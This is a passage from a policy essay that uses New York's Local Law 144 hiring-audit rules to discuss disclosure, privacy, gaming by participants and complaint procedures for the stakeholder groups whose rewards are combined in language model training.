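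The published audits may also over-represent favourable results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought that many hiring tools fell below that line, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the study began. Fines for a single continuing violation are at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more, so a lawyer might advise a company not to publish.

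Even published audits can be hard to find and track. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them, and could match only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the city in a machine-readable format, and the city to keep them all in a public archive.

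AI developers would need such an archive too, but it wouldn't settle which developers the rule covers. A rule that covers only developers who "combine group rewards" would let each developer decide whether its training method fits that description. If every developer above a certain size had to file something, even just a signed statement that it used no groups, outsiders would have a specific claim to challenge.

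### Privacy, gaming and reluctance to measure

The data that help critics most can also expose individuals. If a developer publishes an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric mean of 30 for the two people in group {a, b}, anyone can work out that their rewards are 90 and 10. Publishing alternative groupings adds to the risk. If a group of 21 people averages 40, and the same group without one person averages 41, that person's reward must be 20.

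Withholding figures for small groups prevents this, but it also makes those groups harder to defend. Under New York's 2 per cent rule, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, mostly for Indigenous groups. A developer could instead publish every group's name and size, and show the other figures for small groups only to an independent checker bound to secrecy.

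Participants can also exploit a published rule. If every group has equal weight, anyone who sees the group sizes knows that joining the smallest group would give them the most influence. The developer can prevent this for one model by fixing memberships before publishing the sizes, but if it uses the same groups for the next model, everyone already knows which group was smallest.

Disclosure can also discourage developers from measuring anything, and this problem is harder to avoid. A company that never estimates rewards by region has no evidence to publish that it treats older northerners badly. Wright and colleagues describe the same incentive for employers, and point out that no federal body had promised to protect employers who publish audits from having the results used against them. Such a promise would make honest measurement safer for companies, but it would take away some of the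 evidence that injured people could use in court.

### What contestation needs besides publication

Even complete data change nothing unless somebody has the right to act on them. Local Law 144 doesn't let job seekers sue, and it provides no way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is exempt. Job seekers can complain to the city, but Wright and colleagues knew of nobody who had when they published their study. In a system for stakeholder groups, any member of an affected group, or any organisation acting for the group, should be able to file a complaint. An organisation that hears from hundreds of older northerners about poor answers might suspect the age bands, which one person getting poor answers would have no reason to do.

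Complaints also need deadlines, both for filing and for the decision. Cooper v. Harris, a case about two districts on the map North Carolina used in 2012, reached its final ruling only in 2017, but a language model may be out of use within a year. The developer could publish its groups a few weeks before release and accept complaints during that time. Later complaints would apply to its next model.

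Neither the developer nor an auditor it pays should decide the complaint. The calculation is simple, but whoever does it needs the rewards for each cell, the shortlist of policies, and the power to demand both. New York's enforcement agency has such powers in consumer protection cases. According to WilmerHale, its commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the agency can ask a court for injunctions and restitution.

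Finally, a successful complaint has to change the policy. New York can fine an employer for failing to publish an audit, but its hiring law neither requires the employer to fix a tool with bad results nor explains how. For stakeholder groups, the developer could add the complainants as a separate group and choose again from its shortlist of policies. If every policy on the list served them badly, the developer would have to retrain the model with the new groups. People whom the new policy treats badly might then complain too. The complaints must eventually end if complainants can only split groups, not merge them, because the groups will reach the minimum size. But each split leaves fewer people in a group, so later complaints rest on less reliable averages.
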